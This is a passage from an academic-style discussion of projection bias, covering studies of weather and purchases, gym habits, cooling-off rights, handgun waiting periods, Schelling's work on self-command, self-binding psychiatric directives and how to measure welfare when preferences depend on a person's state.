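Air conditioner purchases can help show whether hot weather distorts buyers' forecasts or their attention. A buyer who, on a hot day, overestimates how many hot days are coming or how much she will mind them should also expect to run the machine for longer. An efficient model, which uses less electricity per hour, should then seem more worthwhile to her. But *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* reports that the air conditioners people search for and buy because of hot weather tend to be less efficient, and that buyers search less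 intensively when it is hotter. Both findings fit the view that heat draws attention to immediate relief and away from the electricity bill.

These findings also fit a simpler explanation, that people in a hot flat sensibly buy the first machine a shop can deliver. Buyers of tumble dryers, however, searched more intensively when temperature and wind speed rose. Washing dries well outdoors in such weather, so these buyers were presumably in less of a hurry. Urgency and attention both explain this contrast better than projection bias does.

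The weather studies therefore show that temporary conditions influence large and lasting purchases, and the returned coats make it unlikely that the cause is only better information or earlier buying. The studies are less reliable as measurements of α. If salience caused part of the effect in the catalogue data, estimating α as if projection bias caused all of it will give too high a value.

### Paying people to go to the gym

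A person's state can also be a habit, which builds up over weeks. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, tried to create a gym habit and tested whether people foresaw it. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they did not exercise regularly at any gym, and analysed data from 111. Everyone could earn $25 for a single visit in the first week, so that they all learned where the lockers were. Then 54 randomly chosen participants could earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks, and 43 did so.

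Just before and just after the paid month, participants in both groups predicted how often they would go in each of five later weeks. The researchers then counted their visits from card swipes at the door. Before the paid month, both groups predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they later made, depending on how much the researchers offered to pay per visit. Afterwards, they still predicted two to four times as many.

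Acland and Levy attributed most of this optimism to a failure to foresee present bias. They also mentioned that people's state at the time could explain some of it, since the first predictions came early in the autumn term, when people may have been enthusiastic and expected to stay that way. Between the two meetings, the average prediction fell by about 0.7 visits a week. It fell by about as much when the researchers compared only predictions made the same number of weeks in advance, so people were not simply becoming more realistic as the date came closer.

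Acland and Levy tested for projection bias by examining whether paid participants foresaw the habit they would form. Over the eight weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group made 0.188 more visits a week than the comparison group, relative to each group's attendance before the experiment. The difference had largely faded after the winter break. If the paid participants had foreseen the effect, their initial predictions would have included it, and they would have revised those predictions by as much as the comparison group did. Instead, they lowered their predictions by 0.421 visits a week less than the comparison group. Acland and Levy concluded that paid participants had not expected the habit and recognised it only once they had it.

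In an earlier version of the paper, they used this to calculate α. They estimated that the habit made a visit worth $2.60 more to someone who had acquired it, but that participants had expected it to add only $0.16. By this estimate, participants foresaw only about 6 percent of the change in their own tastes. This gives an α of 0.94, which makes their bias two or three times as strong as that of the catalogue customers.

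This figure has not held up. März (2019) showed in his *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* that Acland and Levy misreported some of their estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm a habit effect. If no habit formed, people who predicted none were right. Even as first reported, the result was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.095 and a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.37 visits a week. It also depended on unpaid predictions. Participants had put a price on coupons worth $1 to $7 for each visit in a given week, which gave them a reason to predict their attendance carefully. But the paid group's extra visits disappeared in the weeks when people held these coupons.

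If März is right, the smaller fall in the paid group's predictions needs another explanation. Its members had just spent a month going to the gym twice a week, and may have overestimated how much of the routine they would keep. That would also be projection bias, but about losing a habit instead of acquiring one. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the estimate of 0.421 is imprecise.

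März's correction concerns only the habit and does not change the evidence of general optimism about attendance. That optimism may explain why participants tended to value the coupons at slightly less than the payments they expected to earn from them. On average, they did not seem to want the extra incentive to attend. Few people will buy a course that promises to build a lasting habit if they don't expect the habit to form. Acland and Levy suggested using the optimism in a contract that lets members set their own attendance target and charges them a penalty if they miss it.

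### Rights to cancel

Legislators have tried to protect people from purchases made in a passing state. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule gives buyers three business days to cancel most sales of $25 or more made at their home. The rule also covers more expensive purchases at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, but not orders made entirely online, by post or by telephone. The European Union goes further by generally giving buyers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from contracts made on the doorstep or at a distance. Exceptions include perishable food and made-to-measure goods.

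A doorstep salesman can excite a customer, frighten her about burglars or make her feel rude for refusing, and these feelings fade after he leaves. Someone who orders shoes online may be calm, but she can't try them on. If she returns them because they pinch, she has learned about the shoes, and her state when she ordered them may have had nothing to do with the return. High return rates for clothes bought online are therefore poor evidence of purchases made in hot states. Conlin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing orders placed on colder and warmer days, since a coat is no more likely to be the wrong size when the customer orders it on a cold day.

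A right to cancel could help the woman who bought a tent on a sunny Saturday, in the example based on the model by Loewenstein and colleagues. If she reconsiders on an ordinary day, she sees that the tent is worth 20 less to her than its price and returns it. But if returning it costs her 25 in time and trouble, she will keep it on an ordinary day and return it only if she reconsiders on a day when a tent appeals to her distinctly less than usual.

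A right to cancel can also cause mistakes. Even if the tent were cheap enough to be worth buying, she might return it on a wet day, although she could usually buy it again later.

It also matters when the cancellation period starts and how long it lasts. In the European Union, the 14 days for goods begin on delivery, so a customer who orders a coat during a cold snap can probably reconsider in milder weather. Three business days from signing may be long enough for the influence of a salesman's visit to fade, but would often be too short to outlast a heatwave.

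Few people seem to use their right to cancel a doorstep sale. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer a cooling-off period, they reported that customers rarely cancelled. The sellers were describing their own customers, and those who used the most pressure may have been the least likely to reply. Even if their reports were accurate, rare cancellation has several possible explanations. Most buyers may be content, in which case the right is not much needed. The rule may also be working well, by discouraging sellers from pressing people into purchases they would later cancel.

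A cooling-off period would be working badly if buyers regretted their purchases but did not know they could cancel, kept putting off the cancellation letter, or had grown attached to what they had bought, as the owners of the coffee mugs did. Giving up a vacuum cleaner after two days in the house may be harder than refusing it would have been.

Researchers could estimate how many buyers regret a purchase by asking them some weeks later whether they would make it again, then comparing the share who say no with the share who cancelled. If one buyer in five would not buy again and only one in a hundred had cancelled, the right to cancel would be failing most of the people it was meant for.

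### Waiting periods for handguns

A waiting period delays a purchase whether or not the buyer wants time to think, unlike a right to cancel, which takes effect only if the buyer acts. Some American states make people wait several days between starting to buy a handgun and taking it home. These laws are meant to give anyone who wants a gun because of a moment of rage or despair time to feel differently before they have it.

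Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in state waiting-period laws since 1970 to estimate how the laws affect gun deaths. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that introduced or repealed a waiting period with the change elsewhere at the same time. In an invented example, gun homicides fall from 400 to 350 a year in a state that introduces a waiting period and rise from 400 to 420 in a similar state that doesn't. If the first state would otherwise also have had 420, the law reduced its gun homicides by 70, or about 17 percent. Luca and colleagues found a reduction of roughly this size.

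States may choose to change their laws when crime is already rising or falling, so the researchers also used the Brady Act, a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a waiting period on states without one. Congress imposed it on all of these states at once, so its timing is less likely to reflect what was happening in any one of them. In this second comparison, waiting periods were also associated with fewer homicides.

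MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports that, on these estimates, existing laws prevent about 750 gun homicides a year, and similar laws in all the other states would prevent 910 more. It also reports that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by up to 11 percent. The homicide figures look more precise than they are, because they are only as reliable as the 17 percent estimate they are based on.

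Other researchers have not confirmed the effect on homicide. In 2000, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook studied the Brady Act by comparing states that had to change their practice with states whose laws were already strict enough. They found no clear effect on homicide or on suicide overall, although gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. In 2018, Griffin Edwards and his colleagues estimated that laws delaying handgun purchases reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5 percent. They found no significant rise in suicides by other means and no significant effect on homicide.

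Homicide is difficult to study in this way because it changed so much for other reasons. Gun homicides in the United States rose steeply in the late 1980s, peaked in 1993 and then fell for years, much more sharply in some states than in others. Estimates can therefore depend heavily on which years researchers include and how they allow for each state's existing trend. The Brady Act also required background checks, which stop some people from buying a gun however long they wait. Suicide rates were steadier, and the results for suicide are more consistent. All three studies found fewer gun suicides in at least some groups, although their estimates of the effect's size differed.

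The three researchers behind the 17 percent figure also argued publicly for these laws in *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation* (2020), a memo to Vermont legislators. They pointed out that waiting periods save lives without restricting who can own a gun, and that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and gun owners support them. They had no outside funding and no connection with any lobby group. But the memo doesn't make the homicide estimate any more certain. Waiting periods also have a drawback for some buyers. A woman who wants a gun because a violent former partner has threatened her must wait as long as the partner would.

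### Why a delay changes what people do

If everyone who bought a handgun had a settled purpose, a waiting period would postpone deaths by a few days without reducing their number over a year. A lasting reduction suggests that something about the buyers or their circumstances changed during the wait. The obvious explanation is that anger or despair faded. But as Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* noted, nobody knows exactly why waiting periods work, and the opportunity for a crime may pass. The delay may stop a man who wants a gun for a robbery on Saturday but can't collect it until Tuesday, even if he is just as willing to rob someone as before.

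Some buyers may also not bother to make a second trip to the shop. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know who fails to collect a gun and why. If cooling off is the main explanation, a waiting period should have its largest effect on impulsive killings, such as those that follow a quarrel at home, and little effect on people who already own a gun. Most of the benefit should also come from the first few days of waiting, so extending the wait from three days to ten would prevent relatively few further deaths.

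Christoph Koenig and David Schindler studied the surge in demand for guns in the United States that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states where buyers had to wait, which suggests that some people wanted a gun only briefly. Homicide rates during those months were slightly lower in those states, and the difference seemed to come mainly from impulsive assaults and domestic violence. But surges in demand are unusual, and people who buy a gun during one may be less sure they want it than other buyers.

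If cooling off does explain the fall in deaths, then a passing state affected what people did, but it doesn't follow that their later choice was better. In homicide cases, we don't have to compare the buyer's two preferences, because the victim's interest in staying alive is reason enough to prefer the delay. The comparison does matter for suicide, since the person who would have died is also the person whose wishes changed, and the statistics show only that fewer people died. Most of us would say the delay was good for that person because death can't be undone and despair distorts judgement, but neither reason comes from the number of deaths.

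The order of the two states also matters, because a delay lets the later preference prevail. A waiting period for guns works only because rage and despair tend to come first. An addict who calmly decides to enter a clinic but has to wait three weeks for a place may be craving the drug when a bed becomes free. If she turns it down, the delay has changed the outcome, as it does for the buyer who never collects his gun, but here it has replaced a calm decision with one made in a hot state.

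## Whether the calm judgement should prevail

A man who never collects the gun he ordered in despair and an addict who turns down a bed in a clinic have both replaced an earlier preference with a later one. Most people would welcome the first change of mind and regret the second, which suggests that they favour the calm preference whenever it comes. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) asked whether they are right in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, which begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows that leaving the wound untreated is dangerous, but he begs them not to burn him. They ignore him, and he later bears them no grudge.

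Schelling distinguished such conflicts from ordinary changes of appetite. Someone who has just had breakfast can order a sensible dinner because she wants her evening preferences to decide what she eats then. Read and van Leeuwen's rule for decisions with later consequences covers this case. But someone who knows she will want to watch a late film may ask for a hotel room without a television. Schelling said he would pay extra to have the set disconnected. The hotel guest predicts her later preference correctly and still wants to frustrate it, so a better forecast would not settle which preference should govern.

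### Arguments for the calm state

People usually take more into account when they are calm. Schelling imagined a man freezing to death in the woods who feels drowsy instead of cold and tells his rescuers to leave him alone. They should ignore him, because he cannot bring the consequences to mind. Schelling compared such a person's preferences to a map that is only partly lit. In someone who is overexcited, parts of the map are too bright, which hides the rest just as well.

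Calm people can overlook things too. *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation* (Cowen, 1991) suggests that a person who sets rules for herself may focus so hard on her goal that she loses sight of what she gives up by following the rules. Schelling's earlier essay *The intimate contest for self-command* describes people who starve themselves out of vanity and occasionally give up and have a good meal in good company. At that meal they may remember something the diet had made them forget. If breadth of view is what matters, calm judgement should prevail only when it is the broader one.

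Another argument for following the calm preference is that it lasts longer. Someone who gives away all his money in an evening of joy may spend years wishing he had kept it. But suppose a patient is in severe pain for most of each day and comfortable for only two hours after her medicine. If the longer-lasting preference should prevail, what she wants while in pain would govern, even if she asked to die. Schelling wondered how many of a person's later selves would have to endorse such a request to make a quorum. Counting selves also ignores how strongly each one cares.

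Coming first is no better a reason for a preference to prevail than lasting longer. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, note that economists usually judge a person's welfare by what she wanted at the start, and that critics call this unfair to her later selves. The first preference may also be formed in a hot state, as the hungry shopper's is.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different basis for choosing between desires. In a 1971 essay, he observed that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a desire he does not identify with. A willing addict is glad of his craving. Frankfurt's distinction does not depend on calmness, since people can reflect in any state, but it gives a reason to prefer the calm judgement if people reflect better when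 calm. The distinction fits Charlie T well, because he rejected his craving for heroin even while acting on it.

The distinction is less helpful when the reflection has gone wrong. A girl with anorexia may calmly endorse her wish to starve and regard her hunger as foreign to her, although her hunger is a much better guide to what she needs. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so Frankfurt needed a further reason to give it authority.

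The argument from later costs sounds the fairest, but those costs do not always fall on the calm person. They do when a friend asks you to stop him drinking too much at a party. If he shouts insults at his employer while drunk, he will have to face the consequences sober, and Schelling noted that you will have to explain yourself to the sober man, not to the one who demanded another drink. But a pregnant woman who rules out anaesthesia a month before the birth feels no labour pain when she decides, and she will feel all of it if her midwives hold her to the decision.

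### Arguments for the hot state

As a boy, Schelling saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He was warm when he put the blanket aside. In the night he woke too cold to get up and fetch it, and resolved to keep it the next time. But at the next bedtime, warm and dreaming of Antarctica, he put it aside again. Even as an adult, he did not know whether the plan would have been worth the cold nights.

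Ahab's case is harder because his life is at stake. Schelling first thought it easy, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards, but then he began to doubt how much his thanks would prove. A person who has recovered still has the benefit of the burning and no longer has the pain, so he gives thanks when the burning seems most worthwhile. Schelling imagined learning, after he had thanked everyone, that his other leg was infected and had to be burned too. He might then want to withdraw his thanks, in case people took them as consent.

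He concluded that he could not tell whether an hour of extreme pain was worse than death. He thought the comparison as impossible as weighing one person's pain against another's life. He sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but he was facing no pain himself, and whenever he tried to imagine the pain properly, his resolve weakened and he stopped. He put his question as "Which side am I on?", and Daniel Read, who co-wrote the Amsterdam snack study, echoed it in the title of an article on the ethics of self-command, *Which side are you on?* (Read, 2006).

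Someone in agony knows something that a calm planner does not, but he knows only one of the two things he has to compare. Ahab learns from the pain how bad the burning is, but nothing about what another twenty years at sea would be worth to him. His knowledge is a good reason to listen to him about the pain, and a weaker reason to let him make the whole decision.

Schelling also described a patient who needs an operation but is allergic to anaesthetics. He signs a witnessed request that the surgeons carry on however much he begs them to stop. Schelling expected them to honour it, and thought a surgeon might even strap the patient's head still so that he could not speak. The obvious objection is that the patient agreed before he could know what the operation would be like. The objection would be weaker if he had already been through the same operation and signed again, although Loewenstein's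 account of memory implies that he would have forgotten some of the pain by then.

The surgical patient can at least look back on the decision later. In another of Schelling's cases, a man asks a friend to make sure that he dies if certain gruesome and degrading things happen to him, and to disregard any later plea to live. Those things happen, and he pleads to live, arguing persuasively that the person who made the request could not have known what he knows now. His friend has to decide whether this is, in Schelling's words, "the moment of truth or the moment of derangement". Whichever he decides, no one who has experienced the alternative will be able to confirm that he chose correctly.

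Some patients alternate between pleading to die at night and feeling relieved at midday that nobody took them seriously. Schelling thought it might be a mistake to look for the real self behind such pleas, because both selves could be real. He compared them to conjoined twins who must live or die together but do not share pain. The problem is then to treat both selves fairly, and the usual arguments about which state is more authentic do not help.

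How we describe the patient can also determine which of his preferences seems calm. Schelling found that people tend to side with the patient's wish to live when it is presented simply as a strong wish at one time, with an equally strong wish to die at another. But one can also describe the same patient as preferring to be dead and being horrified by the process of dying. His wish to die then resembles Ahab's lasting aim of long-term survival, and his wish to live resembles Ahab's terror of the iron.

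### When acting against one's judgement makes sense

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argued that a person can be more rational when she acts against her considered judgement than when she follows it. In one of her examples, Emily, a student, believes she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and unhappy for reasons that count against staying, such as a poor fit between the work and what she cares about, but she has not put them together. One day she gives in to the feeling and leaves. She thinks she is being irrational, although leaving fits her beliefs and desires better than staying would.

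Arpaly made a related point about moral credit using Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes that helping Jim to escape from slavery is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to report Jim. When two men hunting for runaway slaves question him, he cannot do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he despises himself for being too weak to do right. Arpaly holds that Huck acted well because he was responding to Jim as a fellow human being, an excellent reason even though Huck's own moral theory did not recognise it.

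If Arpaly is right, a person's considered judgement reflects only the part of her understanding that she has managed to put into an argument, and her feelings can reflect the rest. A woman may calmly decide that her marriage is safe, yet feel afraid when she hears her husband's car. Her fear might be the better guide if it comes from signs of danger that she has noticed but explains away when she is calm.

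Arpaly's argument favours a feeling only when the feeling responds to good reasons, though, so it gives no general authority to hot states. Huck's sympathy came from living on a raft with Jim, not from a visceral state like hunger or drug craving. Loewenstein pointed out that people with phobias usually know that what they fear is harmless, yet stay afraid. So we need to ask whether a feeling would change if the relevant facts did. Emily's restlessness would probably lift if her research started to suit her, whereas Charlie T's craving did not weaken even though using heroin would be a disaster.

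### Deciding by the kind of error

Since each argument for the calm state has exceptions, perhaps neither state should have standing authority. Jon Elster, a political theorist, proposed a way to avoid this conclusion. He noticed that usually only one side of a divided person plans ahead to restrain the other, and suggested treating the planner as the authentic self. Cowen replied that impulsive people plan too. He cited Robert Merton's study of radio appeals for war bonds during the Second World War, in which some listeners telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Similarly, a person might accept work that keeps her on call at weekends so that she has an excuse to avoid an alcohol-free camping trip.

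Cowen also argued that there is no initial reason to want the rule-making side to win. He thought people become rigid and frustrated when it wins too often, and gave Immanuel Kant as an extreme example. According to his biographer, Kant suppressed thirst, coughs and headaches by force of will, and regulated his daily walk to avoid sweating or breathing through his mouth.

The alternative is to look for an error in each case and reject whichever preference depends on it. This is attractive because it explains why some cases are easy. The man in the snow is wrong about his condition, and a shopper who buys three pizzas while hungry is wrong about how hungry he will be on Thursday. But it is useful only if we can identify errors without first assuming that one state is right. It would be circular to call a choice mistaken merely because the person was aroused when she made it, or because she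 disapproved of it once she was calm.

One of Schelling's thought experiments shows what independent evidence might look like. A man faces 30 minutes of intense pain. After the first five minutes he can stop it by hitting a button, but then it starts again the next day. It ends for good only when he endures the full 30 minutes. If he hits the button as soon as he can each day, by the sixth day he has suffered as much as if he had held out once, and in a year he will suffer for more than 30 hours.

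Schelling wanted a friend to disconnect the button and expected to thank him. He also hoped he would disconnect it himself if he could, even while in pain. We can agree with him without ranking life above pain, or calm above agony, because everything at stake is the same kind of pain. Unless tomorrow's pain counts for almost nothing, a man who cares only about suffering less works against his own aim by hitting the button. Ahab's case is different because we can't calculate how many minutes of burning a year of life is worth.

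Forecasts provide another independent check, because researchers can compare them with what happens. The comparison can reveal errors made in either state. Smokers in Sayette's study who made their predictions while calm were wrong, and a hungry shopper would be too. What a person says during the act is also fairly independent evidence, as in Charlie T's case.

How the state came about might also matter. Loewenstein reports that skilled lawyers ask a witness harmless background questions first and save the damaging ones until she is tired and likely to make concessions just to end the session. Her answers deserve suspicion because someone who stood to gain from her tiredness exploited it. But they may still be true, so the way they were obtained is evidence of a bad procedure and only indirectly of bad answers.

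Indulgence by itself is not evidence of error. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, define a failure of self-control as a choice that violates a more important long-term goal and that the person expects to regret. On this definition, someone who enjoys a slice of cake has not failed if eating it violates no such goal. It matters that the regret is expected, because the person can then see the problem when she chooses. If later regret were enough, the judgement made in whichever state came second would prevail.

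Bernheim and Rangel wanted strong scientific evidence of faulty decision-making before anyone overrides a choice. This standard would let many hot preferences stand, and it would leave some conflicts unresolved. Suppose Ahab correctly foresees both the pain and his later life, but wants to refuse the iron while he is in pain and later wants to have accepted it. He has made no error, and the sailors still have to decide whether to hold him or let him go.

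In milder cases, a procedure can take the preferences of both states into account. Schelling described an imaginary device that punishes a smoker whenever it detects nicotine. She can switch it off, but only with three hours' notice. If her craving passes within that time, she can cancel the notice, and if it lasts, she can smoke. Some people follow the same rule without a device. The rule lets them act on a desire only if it lasts, without anyone having to decide which desire is authentic. It would not have helped Ahab, whose wound needed immediate treatment, and it does not help someone whose suffering is worst during the three hours.

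### Promises that the other state can cancel

People who want protection from their own later wishes get little help from the law. In the United States, as Schelling observed, someone can check into a weight-loss clinic but cannot authorise it to keep her there once she asks to leave. Dr Jekyll can ask people to lock him up, but they have to release Mr Hyde when he demands it. Ordinary contracts also restrict a person's freedom, but they are promises to someone else, who can hold her to them. She can release herself from a promise to herself whenever she likes.

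Involving another person does not remove the difficulty. If a friend promises to keep cigarettes from you, it seems that you can release him from the promise because he made it to you, and you will do so just when it was supposed to matter. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab defends duties to oneself despite this problem. He accepts that a person owes them to her present self, who can waive them, but argues that they can still give her a reason to act. Even if he is right, a duty that she can waive does not entitle a clinic to lock her in.

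Schelling saw several dangers in making such commitments legally binding. The wrong self might act first, so that Mr Hyde obliges Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the drink that transforms him. Circumstances might change, as when someone who has sworn never to smoke again learns that she is dying of something else and would like a cigarette. Other people might also pressure someone into binding herself. A judge in Los Angeles offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in custody if she agreed to sterilisation. Schelling doubted that her choice was free, since the judge might not have set that sentence if her childbearing had not been at issue. He recommended cautious experiments with adequate safeguards.

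### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

A self-binding directive is an instruction a person gives while well, asking others to override what she says in a later state she foresees. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. It suits bipolar disorder because episodes of severe mania or depression tend to end and later recur, and a patient can learn from earlier episodes what she is likely to do in the next one.

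Suppose a teacher has had three manic episodes. Each began with several nights of almost no sleep, after which she spent her savings and refused all treatment until she was very ill. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write in a directive that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights in a row and starts making large purchases, the hospital should admit and treat her for up to three weeks, even if she objects.

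*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of the views of stakeholders and researchers in Germany, explains how a self-binding directive differs from an ordinary psychiatric advance directive. A member of the treatment team signs it along with the patient, who could write and sign an ordinary one alone. The patient also consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment, and she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

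Germany makes ordinary advance directives binding in mental health care but has no explicit law on self-binding ones. The Netherlands introduced such a law in 2008 and replaced it in 2020 with provisions in a new act on compulsory mental health care. Under Dutch law, the patient and the clinician responsible for her care set out when compulsory care should begin, what it may include and how long it may last. She must be capable of judging her own interests when she signs, and a court must still authorise the compulsory care when it is needed. This protects her from misuse, but it takes time, which can delay treatment the scheme is meant to bring forward.

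*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of patients' opinions, a British study of 932 people who said they had a professional diagnosis of the disorder. Of these, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent were against. The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Of these respondents, 463 were supporters, and 89 percent of the supporters mentioned that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that letting staff detain them when necessary "gives back the power to me."

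These percentages probably overstate support. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to about 20,000 people, and fewer than 6 percent completed it or a parallel version for carers. The question began with the statement that some people think the idea is good, which may have encouraged agreement. It also covered only whether others should respect a person's care plan after she has stopped agreeing with it. In such a plan, a person could ask staff *not* to give her a certain drug, so respondents who answered in favour did not necessarily support compulsory admission.

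A deeper problem is that most people presumably answered the survey while they were fairly well, so it mainly recorded calm people's views on whether calm judgement should prevail. Schelling noticed the same bias in his own thinking about people who refuse to get out of bed. He wrote only when he was awake, so nobody represented the person who wanted to stay in bed. Patients who say after compulsory treatment that it was justified are also judging from only one of the two states, as Ahab was when he bore no grudge.

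Still, many of these respondents were judging from experience, whereas Schelling had only imagined the iron. Of those who gave reasons, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been formally detained. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained (36 percent compared with 25 percent). This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that being detained turns people against the idea. After several episodes, a patient's predictions can also be checked against what she did. If the teacher predicted before her third episode that she would spend her savings and refuse help, and then did both, her forecast was correct, and we can say so without preferring one state to the other.

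### Capacity, liberty and changed minds

Most objections to self-binding directives concern decision-making capacity, a person's ability to understand and weigh the information relevant to a decision. After four sleepless nights, the teacher may still have capacity. If the hospital treats her anyway, it overrides someone who would normally have the legal right to refuse. If it waits until she has clearly lost capacity, she may already have spent her savings, which the directive was meant to prevent.

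Researchers have proposed applying a directive whether or not the patient has capacity, giving her long-term values priority, or making the risk of harm the test. Gergel and colleagues argue that their respondents did not need these solutions, because most described illness as a definite shift from clear to distorted thinking. Only 12 of the 565 worried about a directive taking effect before capacity was lost. But many respondents were describing severe episodes. They may be right that capacity is clearly missing by then, yet the difficulty would remain at the start of an episode, when a directive is supposed to help most.

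Others objected on grounds of liberty. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," wrote one opponent, who claimed a right to make bad decisions. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 thought their wishes when unwell were still valid. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, rejecting assessments of mental capacity and calling for an end to all involuntary treatment, although it also supports advance planning. Gergel and her colleagues think their results challenge the Committee's position, since many patients wanted to be able to arrange their own compulsory treatment.

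A majority cannot waive a minority's rights, but a self-binding directive applies only to the person who makes it, so an opponent who claims the right to make bad decisions can keep that right by not signing. The liberty objection is therefore stronger against pressure to sign than against directives themselves. Four respondents mentioned undue influence from relatives, clinicians or others. If hospitals began discharging people sooner for signing, the choice would start to resemble the one the judge offered in Los Angeles.

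One opponent enjoyed being manic, found it productive and considered depression far more destructive, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both. The disagreement is between patient and doctor, since the patient holds the same opinion when well. A directive that covered only depression would respect that opinion. Overriding the patient's wishes during mania would need a justification other than self-binding.

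People also worried that they would change their minds and forget to update the directive. An expiry date or a yearly review would deal with much of this, as would letting patients revoke a directive whenever they are well. But someone then has to decide whether the teacher is well when she revokes hers, which raises the capacity problem again. A revocation during an ordinary week at work looks considered, but one made on her third night without sleep may be the first sign of the episode that the directive describes. The more precisely she has described the warning signs, the less her doctors will have to rely on their own opinion of what she ought to want.

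### Refusing treatment in advance

Patients can also use advance decisions to refuse treatment. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* reviews two surveys of people with bipolar disorder in England and Wales. About 11 percent of respondents in one and 17 percent in the other had made formal requests about future treatment, while about 10 percent and 6 percent had made formal refusals. Requests and refusals raise different problems when the person's condition will not improve. The teacher will recover and can rewrite her directive if she thinks it was a mistake, but someone who refuses life-saving treatment in advance may never be able to reconsider.

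In some of these cases there is no conflict between states, because the person no longer wants anything. *Self-Determination and Selfhood in Recent Legal Cases* (Suber, 1992) discusses Nancy Cruzan, who was fed through a tube for years after a car crash had left her in a persistent vegetative state at 25. She had made no living will, but had once told a friend that she would not want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". The difficulty was finding out what she had wanted, and deciding whether a casual remark was enough evidence. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

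A patient's earlier wishes can conflict with her interests once she has dementia, because she may still enjoy her life. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a woman with dementia who seemed thoroughly contented, and supposed that, while still competent, she had asked doctors not to treat any serious illness she developed once she had dementia. He argued that they should respect this request because it expressed her view of what made her life as a whole worthwhile. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who had also analysed psychiatric Ulysses contracts, objected that this sacrifices the present patient's interests to the values of someone who could not know what living with dementia would be like.

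The arguments for the calm state mostly favour the judgement that the teacher with bipolar disorder makes when she is well. She considers more then, spends most of her life in that condition, endorses treatment on reflection, and has to repay the debts. The arguments conflict in the case of the patient with dementia. Her earlier self considered more and reflected better, but her later condition will last for the rest of her life, and it is her later self who will die if the doctors follow the refusal. That later self may also be perfectly calm. Supporting self-binding directives because illness temporarily disturbs a person's judgement therefore doesn't automatically justify enforcing an advance refusal against her.

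## Measuring welfare when choices depend on state

Economists usually judge whether a policy makes someone better off by looking at what she chooses. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee at the same price, they infer that she prefers tea and count a policy that gives her tea as an improvement. This method gives conflicting answers when she chooses one thing in a hot state and another in a cold one.

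The usual method of measuring welfare can still work when a person's tastes change with her state. In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel gave the example of a choice between five days' holiday now and ten days in three months. Someone may prefer the short holiday when she is stressed and the long one when she is relaxed. The method works if, when relaxed, she agrees that the short holiday is right for her whenever she is stressed, but it fails if she would want to stop herself from taking it.

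Economists and psychologists have proposed several ways to measure welfare in such cases, and an invented example can show how four of them differ. A woman is deciding whether to stay out dancing until dawn. The night is worth 9 to her if she is excited, but only 1 if she is calm. Being tired from lost sleep is worth −2 to her on each of the next three days, when she will be calm, but would be worth 0 if she were still excited. She makes a plan in the afternoon, while calm, and reconsiders at midnight, when she is excited.

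### True utility in each state

Loewenstein and colleagues judge behaviour by whether it maximises a person's total true utility over time. This means valuing each consequence in the state in which she will experience it, then adding up the values. Read and van Leeuwen's rule about later consequences gave no clear answer for acts with consequences in both hot and cold states. Adding the values does give an answer, because each state determines only the value of the consequences experienced in it.

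The night out is worth 9 − 3 × 2 = 3 overall, so she should stay. Suppose that α, the strength of her projection bias, is 0.5. In the afternoon she expects the night itself to be worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. She predicts the tiredness correctly, because she will be calm then too. Her total is 5 − 6 = −1, so she plans to go home early. At midnight she values the night itself at 9, but she expects each day's tiredness to subtract only 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Her total is now 9 − 3 = 6, so she stays.

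If the tiredness costs 4 a day instead of 2, the same calculation shows that she should go home.

| Cost per day | True total | Calm forecast | Hot forecast | Whose choice is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | −1 | +6 | The calm woman's |
| 4 | −3 | −7 | +3 | The excited woman's |

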